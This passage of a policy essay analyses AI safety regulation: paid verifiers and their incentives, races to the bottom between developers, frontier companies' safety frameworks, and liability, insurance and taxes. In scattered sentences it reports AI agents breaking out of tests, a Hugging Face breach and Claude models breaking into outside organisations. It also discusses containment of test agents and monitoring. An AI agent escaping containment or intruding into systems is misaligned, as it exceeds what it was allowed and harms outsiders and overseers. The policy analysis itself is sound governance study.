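A legal duty to obtain a certificate can weaken even the buyers' influence. Clark and Hadfield describe how this happened with credit ratings. In the 1930s, American rules began to use bonds' ratings to restrict which ones banks could hold, and from 1973 many rules referred to ratings from a few agencies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognised. A company then needed a good rating to sell its bonds to banks and pension funds, whether or not those buyers believed the rating. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy says the companies were buying a "regulatory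 license". Similarly, a developer under the FRONTIER Act would need an IVO that the Under Secretary accepts, and buyers' trust would matter much less.

### Evidence from factories, garages and bond ratings

The best evidence on verifiers paid by the companies they check comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 factories and randomly assigned about half of them to a different system. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Technicians repeated some of the measurements as a check. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

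Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while check measurements showed that about 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The factories responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people.

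The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show which mattered most. It also concerned something easy to measure again, since a technician can return to a chimney a week later. By contrast, two competent teams may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

Unlike the Gujarat study, which didn't vary the number of competing auditors, *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined competition directly. It used 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. The state restricted what garages could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways left to attract drivers. The study was observational, and garages with many competitors nearby may differ in other ways. But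 the situation is close to the clinic's, because drivers wanted to pass and other people breathed the exhaust.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of a third rating agency, Fitch, in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. Fitch issued roughly one in ten corporate bond ratings in the late 1990s and about one in three a decade later. In industries where Fitch's share grew more, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

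This result is less secure than the one from Gujarat. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after allowing for lasting differences between industries that might affect both. In one case, competition made ratings stricter. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that when S&P entered the market for rating American insurers, long dominated by the agency A.M. Best, it demanded more for a comparable rating than A.M. Best did. Strong insurers wanted the tougher rating because it set them apart. They could expect some reward for it, since policyholders lose money if their insurer fails.

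S&P charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging issuers, as Moody's already did. Before the change, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose and the gap disappeared, according to a 2012 study by Jiang, Stanford and Xie. The number of agencies hadn't changed, which suggests that S&P's ratings rose because issuers were now paying for them, rather than because competition had increased.

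A damaged reputation doesn't necessarily make a judge stricter either. Clark and Hadfield cite research by Baghai and Becker showing that, after errors forced S&P to withdraw some ratings, it recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Altogether, the evidence supports Weil's objection quite well where outsiders bear the harm, and less well where the people relying on the verdict also suffer if it is wrong.

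### Changing who chooses and who pays

California's rule that payment can't depend on the result is a start, but the developer can still hire a different verifier next year. A verifier that expects to lose the clients it fails still has a financial reason to pass them.

Random assignment removes that threat. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the government could draw a verifier for each of them from the licensed list. But verifiers would no longer compete for clients, so they would have less reason to invest in better or cheaper methods, which a regulatory market is meant to encourage. A government could restore some competition, this time over accuracy, by assigning more work to verifiers whose findings had held up best when others repeated their tests. The government would also have to match verifiers to the work, since a team that specialises in biological weapons may know little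 about isolating agents.

Re-checks could work even if developers went on choosing. Suppose a verifier makes $3 million from a client that it would lose by failing it, and its licence is worth $20 million in future profit. Let r be the chance that the government re-checks the assessment, d the chance that the re-check exposes a false pass, and k the chance that the government then revokes the licence. With G for the value of the client and L for the value of the licence, honesty pays when

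r × d × k × L > G.

If a re-check exposes a false pass half the time and exposure always leads to revocation, the government has to re-check at least 30% of assessments. This partly answers Weil's claim that a government able to police verifiers could do their work itself, because repeating 30% of the assessments takes fewer experts than doing all of them.

But the government has to pay for the re-checks. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the American aviation regulator had delegated much of its certification work to manufacturers' own staff. Clark and Hadfield cite a 2015 official report that found one inspector was responsible for almost 400 of these staff and had reviewed the work of nine, or about 2%, in a year. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, but it doesn't specify how often this should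 happen.

A more encouraging example is the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single private audit of a manufacturer. The manufacturer pays for the audit, but officials sometimes observe the auditor. By August 2018 the programme had 14 auditing organisations and 2,711 participating manufacturers. Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to say how well it worked, but they expected it to resist capture better than a national scheme, because an auditor that won over one government would still have to satisfy the others.

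### Whether anyone would revoke a licence

If the government in the example revoked only one licence in four after exposing a false pass, even re-checking every assessment wouldn't be enough to deter false passes. The expected penalty would be 0.5 × 0.25 × $20 million, or $2.5 million, which is less than the client is worth to the verifier.

Governments have found it hard to punish private evaluators that everyone relies on. Regulators couldn't credibly threaten to withdraw recognition from a large credit rating agency, because so many rules referred to the agencies. A 2006 American law also barred the SEC from regulating the agencies' methods. The FRONTIER Act improves on that law by requiring the Under Secretary to approve a verifier's methods and to revoke its licence if they become obsolete. But the threat to revoke a licence could easily lose credibility too. If there were only two verifiers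 and one lost its licence, the other might not have the staff to take on its clients.

The small number of frontier AI developers makes this more likely. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could more easily oversee five or ten private regulators than a thousand companies, but they admit that a market with only two or three companies can't support competing regulators. The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold probably covers only a handful of developers, so there could be as many verifiers as clients, and a verifier that lost one client might lose a large part of its income. Smaller developers and companies that build products on AI models could support a larger market, but the bill doesn't require them to hire an IVO.

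Waiting for disasters is a poor way to decide which licences to revoke. Suppose one verifier has ten clients that each carry a 2% yearly chance of a grave attack, and a better verifier has ten clients that each carry a 1% chance. If the government revoked a licence after the first attack, the worse verifier would have a 64% chance of losing its licence within five years, and the better one a 40% chance. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem because the models a verifier checks can fall short of acceptable mitigation before anyone is hurt, though someone still has to recognise the shortfall.

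In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied what governments should reward private regulators for, using a model in which developers and regulators gradually copy whichever behaviour has been most profitable. In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch tends to fail, because developers adjust to how hard regulators are looking, and regulators then have little reason to invest in better methods. A regulator good enough to deter all unsafe behaviour would earn no bounties. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

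That result is about simulated companies, and it too relies on a government that can find what the regulators missed. The government could test verifiers' checks of isolation fairly easily by building a practice network with one connection left open on purpose, mixing it in with a verifier's ordinary work, and seeing whether the verifier finds the connection. The verifier that spends an afternoon on each network would probably miss it, and the government would learn this without waiting for an agent to reach the clinic. Testing a verifier's judgment about weapons is harder, because the government would first need a model whose dangers it already understood.

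## When a lax standard pulls down a strict one

A developer that isolates its agents under the gap rule and hires a thorough verifier spends money that a competitor may save. Suppose the developer switches to the filter rule for that reason, and the competitor responds by dropping some of its own precautions. This is a race to the bottom if each weakens its standard because the other has done so, or soon might, and both end up worse off than if they had stayed strict.

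Developers can adopt a lax standard without being in a race. In the isolation example, the filter rule saved the developer $3.1 million a year, and would have done so without any competitor. An agreement to adopt a strict rule has some chance of working among developers in a race, because they would welcome a way out. But if they all prefer a lax rule, they have no reason to negotiate a strict one, even if the clinic wants them to.

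### Two games

Suppose two developers each choose a strict or a lax standard without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below cover whatever the developers care about, but not losses to outsiders.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both lax | 1 each | 1 each |
| One lax, one strict | Lax gets 4, strict gets 0 | Lax gets 2, strict gets 0 |

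In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer facing a strict competitor gets 4 by being lax and 3 by being strict. Facing a lax competitor, it gets 1 by being lax and 0 by being strict. Each developer does better by being lax whatever the other does, so both are lax and each gets 1.

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. Here a developer that is lax while the other is strict gets only 2, perhaps because customers leave or victims sue, so each developer does best by matching the other. Let p be the probability that the competitor will be strict. Being strict is the better choice when 3p > 2p + (1 − p), which means p is more than one-half. In the prisoner's dilemma the condition is 3p > 4p + (1 − p), which no value of p satisfies.

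In the stag hunt, therefore, a developer that believes its competitor's promise has no reason to break its own, but in the prisoner's dilemma it would still do better by cheating, which would get it 4.

Even in the stag hunt, a developer's promise to be strict is weak evidence that it will be. A developer that planned to be lax would make the same promise, because it would get a payoff of 2 instead of 1 if its competitor were strict. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection in 1990. A developer can answer it by doing something a lax one would avoid, such as letting outsiders inspect its test networks.

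Developers in a prisoner's dilemma can have a reason to stay strict if the game is repeated. Suppose each developer stays strict until the other cheats, and is lax from then on. A developer that cheats gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round, so neither gains by cheating if the chance of another round is always at least one-third. If the competitor takes an extra round to notice, the chance has to be at least 58%. Being lax in secret is therefore more dangerous to an agreement than being lax openly, even when the safeguards are equally poor.

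### The argument about AI developers

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied this reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which they wrote while working at OpenAI. They credited a 2016 paper by Armstrong and others with the idea of a race to the bottom in AI. In such a race, one company spends less on safety to move faster, which lowers its competitors' chances of being first, so they cut their own safety spending to catch up.

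The argument holds only if being first brings a substantial reward. Askell and colleagues concede that companies entering a market later often do better, since they can learn from the leader's mistakes. They argue that drug companies, which also value speed, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, lawsuits and customers make them bear more of the cost of failures.

They identify five things that help companies cooperate, and each corresponds to a number in the games. Greater trust raises p. The other four are a larger gain when both are strict, a smaller loss for a developer that is strict alone, a smaller gain for one that is lax alone, and a worse result when both are lax. For example, if mutual laxity in the stag hunt were worth 0.5 instead of 1, each developer would need to be only one-third confident that the other would be strict.

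Developers' real payoffs depend on whether accidents happen. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, part of a series on modelling AI governance, supposes that a risky step triples a developer's payoff but adds an independent 50% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If both developers are careful, each gets 1. If only one takes the risk, it can expect 1.5 and its careful competitor 0.5. If both take it, each can expect 0.75, less than if both had been careful, and the chance of disaster is 75%. A disaster may also hurt people whose losses aren't in the calculation.

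The result depends on how tempting the risky step is. If it multiplied the payoff by only 1.8, a lone risk-taker could expect 0.9, and neither developer would take the risk even if it distrusted the other. Liability or a fine could reduce the temptation by that much. Companies can also set their own penalties, but Askell and colleagues note that self-regulation has worked better in American nuclear power than in chemicals, possibly because the nuclear industry's body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions.

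### What companies promise if a competitor is lax

Several developers' safety frameworks take competitors' behaviour into account. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025, the company can lower its safeguards against a particular danger if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm what the competitor has done and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

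If two developers both followed the last condition, neither could cause the other to lower its standard, because the laxer one could never claim to be more protective. But a third developer without such a rule could still cause both to lower their standards to just above its own.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk other companies' models already pose when they decide whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, so competitors can influence a release without any formal adjustment. The clause may not last, since OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

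Anthropic's position has changed more. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces an escape clause through successive versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

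Before Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic promised strict safeguards unless competitors were lax. It now promises a more modest set whatever competitors do, and recommends the stricter ones to the whole industry. Version 3.0 also dropped the commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't keep risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, explains that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

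Under version 3.4, Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make a strong case for its safety. The second condition is a strategy for the stag hunt, in which Anthropic is strict if the others are. But a single competitor that is lax, or merely secretive, releases Anthropic from this second commitment. If five competitors each had an independent 90% chance of showing that they were safe, there would be only a 59% chance that all of them did. Anthropic could still choose to pause in other circumstances.

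In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind similarly expected some safeguards to lose much of their social value if only one developer used them, and said its own adoption of them could depend on what others did.

### The developers' reasons and the critics' reply

An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

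One critic in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". Williams and Freund point out that the old policy's escape clause already made it conditional, but they accept that Anthropic let people think otherwise. They also see a downside to losing the pause commitment, because an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and a published report admitting to high risk won't have the same effect.

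They nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably. The old one gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They prefer an honest conditional promise to an unconditional one that nobody expects the company to keep. But they argue that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

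The argument for matching competitors also depends on the type of harm. Strict misuse safeguards may prevent few attacks if attackers can switch to an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Escapes from tests are different, because preventing an escape at one developer doesn't cause one at another. A competitor's lax standard is therefore a poor reason to expose the clinic to that risk. If two developers both follow the filter rule, the chance that at least one agent escapes in a year is about 4%. If only one of them switches to the gap rule, the chance falls to 2.2%.

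The prospect of losing customers to a lax competitor may be a good reason for a strict developer not to pause, but a bad reason for it to weaken its safeguards. Suppose the strict developer's model would carry a 1% yearly risk of a grave accident if it served the whole market, the competitor's would carry 2%, and risk is proportional to market share. With half the market each, the total risk is 1.5%. If the strict developer pauses and loses all its customers, or copies the competitor's safeguards, the total rises to 2%. If it stays strict and its share falls to 40%, the total rises only to 1.6%. Anthropic, to its credit, had not lowered its existing safeguards when it dropped the pause commitment, according to Williams and Freund.

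Another weakness of conditional promises is that competitors must be able to tell who has kept them. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI omitted a required safeguard when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Outsiders can even disagree about who is doing the safety work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies a Financial Times story that it disbanded its preparedness team in July.

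### Has there been a race to the top?

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a race to the top, in which companies compete to have better safeguards. By the company's own account in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post announcing the February changes, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of the first version, and some companies adopted classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. By March 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks. California, New York and the EU then drew on these frameworks in their own rules.

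Imitation wasn't the only cause, however. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. The cause is just as uncertain in a more recent case. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that on 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its guidelines for model behaviour around five values, and compares the change to Anthropic's written "constitution". The resemblance doesn't show that one company copied the other, or that their models became safer.

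Meanwhile, companies have weakened some commitments. Besides dropping the pause, Anthropic stopped promising protection against theft by the most capable governments and made it a recommendation for the industry instead. OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its framework. Competition doesn't explain every change. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, and when Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by one of its security standards in May 2025, it argued that the threat didn't warrant the protection.

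The practices that spread were mostly ones a company could afford alone. Anthropic found that it could introduce its current safeguards at reasonable cost, but it thinks the strictest measures may be impossible without collective action. The research organisation RAND judged that the highest of its security levels for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. This fits the two games fairly well, since a company gains little by skipping a cheap safeguard that also protects its reputation but much more by skipping an expensive one.

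Anthropic now also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works much better than its own and costs no more to introduce. This could spread inexpensive improvements quickly, but it wouldn't help with an expensive safeguard that nobody wants to introduce first.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, it proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported,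 and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns by itself.

Altman's specific pledge was about inspection rather than speed. Inspection is a sensible place to begin because evaluators inside a company can notice sooner if it is secretly lax, and can give competitors a reason to trust the company. An agreement on pace is harder to sustain because a company that breaks it may gain a lead before anyone can respond. Competition law may also restrict what the companies can agree to.

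OpenAI has since slowed down on its own. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which it published on 18 November, confirms that it paused some internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that one halt lasted 11 days. These decisions count against the claim that no company can slow down alone, though 11 days is short and OpenAI acted after its own agents had broken out of tests.

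The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for its most capable training runs. A competitor without the monitoring could do six runs with the computing power that OpenAI needs for five. If OpenAI keeps the monitoring for several years and remains competitive, that may be better evidence that a strict standard can survive than a pledge would be.

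### Competition between jurisdictions

Governments may also lower their standards to attract companies. Askell and colleagues worried that AI companies could relocate easily, so a strict national law might only encourage other countries to offer laxer ones.

A strict standard can also pull up a lax one, which the political scientist David Vogel called the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). American law let California set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the country. Carmakers didn't want to lose such a large market, other states adopted California's limits, and Congress later tightened the national ones. Companies that have already paid to meet a strict rule may support extending it, because their competitors would then have to pay too.

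Anu Bradford's "Brussels effect" is a similar idea about the EU. In her account, a jurisdiction can spread its rules abroad without anyone's agreement if it has a large market, the ability to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make different versions.

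Some AI safety standards meet the last two conditions better than others. Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, so a European rule about training might spread to other countries. A filter on a model's answers is easier to switch on in one country and off in another. A European rule on isolating agents may not reach test laboratories elsewhere unless developers must comply with it to sell the model in Europe.

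Evidence from other fields supports neither a general race to the bottom nor a general race to the top. David Konisky (2007) studied how American states enforced federal pollution rules and found that they responded to the states they competed with for investment. But they didn't respond mainly to laxer competitors, as a race to the bottom would require. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati (2013) found that countries' labour standards tended to fall when others' did, more through weaker enforcement than through weaker laws. A government comparing AI laws should therefore also ask how often anyone checks compliance.

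Some AI companies seem to be meeting several jurisdictions' rules together. In May, OpenAI (2026) published one document explaining how its practices fit both California's frontier AI act and the EU's code. This looks like a small Brussels effect, but it also has a simpler explanation. Both sets of rules drew on the companies' own frameworks, so meeting them together probably required few changes.

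### When no authority stands above the competitors

No regulator can fine both the United States and China, so an agreement between them lasts only if each government prefers keeping it to breaking it, given what it expects the other to do.

A government has good reason to adopt some strict standards even without an agreement. In the isolation example, a government that ignored harm to foreigners would still require the gap rule if more than about 34% of the outsiders' losses fell on its own residents. It would have no reason to wait for the other country, because lax rules there wouldn't make escapes from its own developers any less harmful.

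Agreeing on the pace of development is harder, because each government may fear that the other will use a pause to gain a military or commercial lead. If being ahead is valuable enough, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a summit declaration won't change that. They would need to detect cheating quickly and divide the agreement into steps small enough that neither could gain much from a single breach.

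The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023) proposed an international AI agency that could be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Until the agency existed, the most advanced systems would need approval from the UN Security Council. The United States and China each have a veto there, so either could block the other's systems. Neither is likely to accept that unless it already trusts the other to use the veto only for safety.

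Anthropic suggests that joining a common regime could lower security costs. Developers need the most expensive security against capable attackers outside such a regime, while members wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. The savings would make it more attractive for both countries to keep strict standards. But if a government relaxed its security too early and the other country broke the agreement, the government couldn't recover a stolen copy of a model.

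## When third-party harm justifies a common requirement

No authority stands above the United States and China, but each government can bind the developers within its own reach. It can set a common requirement, a rule that every developer must meet whichever standard it follows. A standard that falls short of the rule is then no longer an option, however many companies prefer it. The argument for such a rule runs as follows:

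1. Some standards leave outsiders exposed to serious harm.
2. The companies that adopt those standards won't correct this themselves.
3. Milder remedies, such as lawsuits, insurance, taxes and disclosure, fall short.
4. A common requirement would reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.
5. A government may therefore exclude standards that fall below it.

The first four claims can be true of one standard and false of another, so a government has to make the argument separately for each standard.

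### Does the standard cause the harm, and will adopters fix it?

After the break-ins of 2026, few people would deny that outsiders are exposed to harm, but it is harder to show that a particular standard is responsible. Courts face a similar question in accident cases. In *Liability for accidents*, Shavell (2008) describes a firm that pollutes an area where some people develop cancer. The firm has to pay only for the cancers it caused, because making it pay for all of them could close a business that does more good than harm. By the same reasoning, we should blame a light misuse standard only for the attacks that a stricter one would have prevented.

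Companies sometimes correct a weak standard without being required to. Informed customers can push them to, as with the contract assistant, though few would do so on the clinic's behalf. Developers also learn from their own accidents, as OpenAI did when it added expensive monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. A government should therefore find out how many developers already meet a requirement before setting it. If all but one do, the requirement will cost the industry little, and its value will depend on how much risk the remaining developer creates.

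### Lawsuits or rules

Liability is the most obvious milder remedy. It leaves a developer free to pick any standard but makes it pay for the resulting harm. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability with regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

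Developers usually know more about their systems than a regulator does, which favours liability over regulation. Shavell (1983) shows in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that a regulator that can't tell which companies are more dangerous has to require the same level of care from all of them. Companies with below-average risks then spend too much on precautions, and those with above-average risks spend too little.

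The strict standard costs $40 million a year and cuts the chance of a serious accident by 1.5 percentage points. If a developer's agents could do $10 billion of damage to outsiders, requiring the standard produces a net gain of $117.5 million a year, counting the developer's own $500 million loss. If some developers test weaker agents that could do only $1 billion of damage to outsiders, the standard prevents expected losses of 1.5% of $1.5 billion, or $22.5 million, so requiring it of them wastes $17.5 million a year. A regulator that couldn't tell the two groups apart should still require the standard if more than about 13% of developers had the stronger agents. Full liability would do better, provided every developer could pay, because each would compare the $40 million with the expected losses the standard would prevent in its own case.

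A regulator sometimes knows more about a danger than developers do. Shavell extends his model to a danger that only the regulator understands. A government institute that receives incident reports from ten developers may well recognise a pattern that none of them could see alone.

Liability works less well if the developer can't pay for all the harm. The developer worth $2 billion would save $30 million by being strict, and would have to be worth about $2.67 billion before full liability changed its choice. Most developers large enough to be covered by the FRONTIER Act could probably pay that much. But suppose an accident would cost $1 trillion, and a precaution that cut its chance by the same 1.5 percentage points cost $4 billion. The precaution would be well worth taking, but liability would lead only developers worth more than about $267 billion to take it.

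A rich developer may still escape a lawsuit because its victims may not know they were harmed. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into hadn't noticed. According to an essay in Noema, current law makes AI developers liable only if they failed to take a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. Competition between standards can make the victim's case harder to prove, because a developer that followed the filter rule can argue that the gap rule was never well established. In the $40 million example, if a rich developer expects to pay a share q of outsiders' losses, the strict standard saves it $(7.5 + 150q) million. It will choose that standard only if q is more than about 22%.

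Courts could make up for victims who don't sue by raising the damages awarded to those who do. Under Shavell's formula, if only one victim in five manages to sue, damages should be five times the harm. But a $10 billion loss would then become a $50 billion claim, which again raises the question of whether the developer can pay.

The last factor, running costs, can favour liability even though lawsuits are expensive. Shavell reports estimates that for every dollar a victim receives, the parties and courts spend at least another dollar on the lawsuit. But a court examines a developer's precautions only after an accident. With a 2% yearly chance of an accident, that happens about once in 50 years, while a verifier enforcing the gap rule has to attack the practice network before every round of tests. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*,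 finds that investigating only after accidents gives negligence law a built-in cost advantage.

A government can use both a legal requirement and liability. In Shavell's 1983 model, using both is best when liability gives companies some of the incentive they need. The requirement can then be lower than it would be by itself, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the law requires. If companies have very little to lose, or hardly ever face lawsuits, liability adds nothing and the government has to rely on the requirement alone.

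AI lawyers disagree about whether liability or regulation should come first. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the risk developers impose on others. On Shavell's analysis, Weil's position is strongest for accidents that developers can pay for and victims can trace to them, and weakest for catastrophes.

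### Punishing developers for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes that courts add punitive damages for smaller accidents related to the larger risk. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

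Suppose the developer worth $2 billion also has a 20% yearly chance of a small escape that does little damage, and the strict standard cuts this to 5%. A serious accident would leave people with $8.5 billion in losses they could never collect, and a 2% yearly chance of that amounts to $170 million a year. A court could therefore charge the developer $850 million in punitive damages for each small escape, because a 20% chance of paying $850 million also amounts to $170 million a year. The strict standard would save the developer 15% of $850 million, or $127.5 million a year, on top of the $30 million it already saved, so the developer would willingly spend the $40 million.

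But if the developer could spend $5 million to prevent the small escapes without making a serious accident any less likely, it would do that instead, and outsiders would be left with the same 2% risk and no warnings. Weil recognises this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes basing punitive damages heavily on how much preventing the small accident tends to reduce the catastrophic risk. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI also concedes that liability has trouble with catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning.

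Trout has other objections. American courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Suitable small accidents may be hard to find. Different juries would make very different estimates, and a developer might see good lawyers as a safer investment than better safeguards. In the example, the court needs to know the 2% figure before a serious accident has happened, and if courts could estimate that reliably, a regulator could too.

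### Compulsory insurance

Weil prefers compulsory liability insurance to verifiers chosen by developers. The required cover would be higher for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by him.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) explains why compulsory insurance could help. Someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm has an expected loss of only $1,000. If the law makes her buy $500,000 of cover, she pays a $5,000 premium, so she takes more of the harm into account when deciding whether to go ahead.

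Suppose the law requires the developer worth $2 billion to buy cover for the other $8.5 billion. A fair premium would be $170 million under the lax standard and $42.5 million under the strict one, so the developer would choose the strict one if the insurer could tell which it followed. If the insurer couldn't tell, it might charge $170 million either way. The developer would then have only $1.83 billion left to lose, and following the strict standard would reduce its expected loss by about $27 million, less than before it bought insurance. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't.

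At present, insurers often don't know which AI models their clients use, or whether the controls their clients describe exist. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this lack of information the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. It mostly discusses businesses that use AI, but an insurer would have the same difficulty with a developer's test network. The paper recommends that governments license independent verifiers to supply the missing information. Insurance may therefore not replace verifiers, but it could let the insurer choose them, and the insurer loses money if a check is careless.

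There is also very little insurance available. CSIS reports that OpenAI's coverage is capped at roughly $300 million, and that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A single faulty model could cause thousands of losses at once, and insurers depend on their clients not all having losses at the same time. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests spreading such losses among investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return for taking on the risk of a disaster. This could increase the supply of insurance, though investors would still need a way to judge the risk.

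Compulsory insurance becomes a ban on development if nobody will sell the required cover, and a ban is much harsher than a rule about isolating agents. Insurance also hardly works if the law shields developers from lawsuits, because premiums reflect only the losses for which a company might have to pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) make this point about premiums in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a comment on a California policy report.

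### Taxes and disclosure

Trout proposes that the government insure losses beyond what private insurers can cover. Developers would have to pay a fee for each large training run, based on regular surveys asking experts, including the developers, how likely various disasters are. The survey method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, so experts do best by answering honestly if most others do. Trout acknowledges that the fee resembles a tax on risk. It could discourage recklessness even if the disaster were too large for any government to compensate the victims.

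A tax influences only what it measures. Trout gives the example of American nuclear plants, whose fees depended on their maximum power and so gave operators no reason to run them more carefully. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, makes the general point that if including a precaution in the calculation of a tax is impractical, the tax gives companies no reason to take it. In the $40 million example, a flat tax of $200 million a year would equal outsiders' expected loss under the lax standard, but the developer would owe the same amount under either standard. The strict standard would still cost $40 million and save the developer only $7.5 million.

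The tax would work if it fell to $50 million for developers that adopted the strict standard. It would have an advantage over a requirement, because a developer for which that standard cost $200 million would rightly pay the tax instead. But to set the tax, the government would have to estimate how much safer the strict standard was, which is most of what it needs to know to require that standard. Weil and Arnold consider a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. Their preferred combination of liability and insurance has the same problem, since an insurer also has to set its price before any harm occurs.

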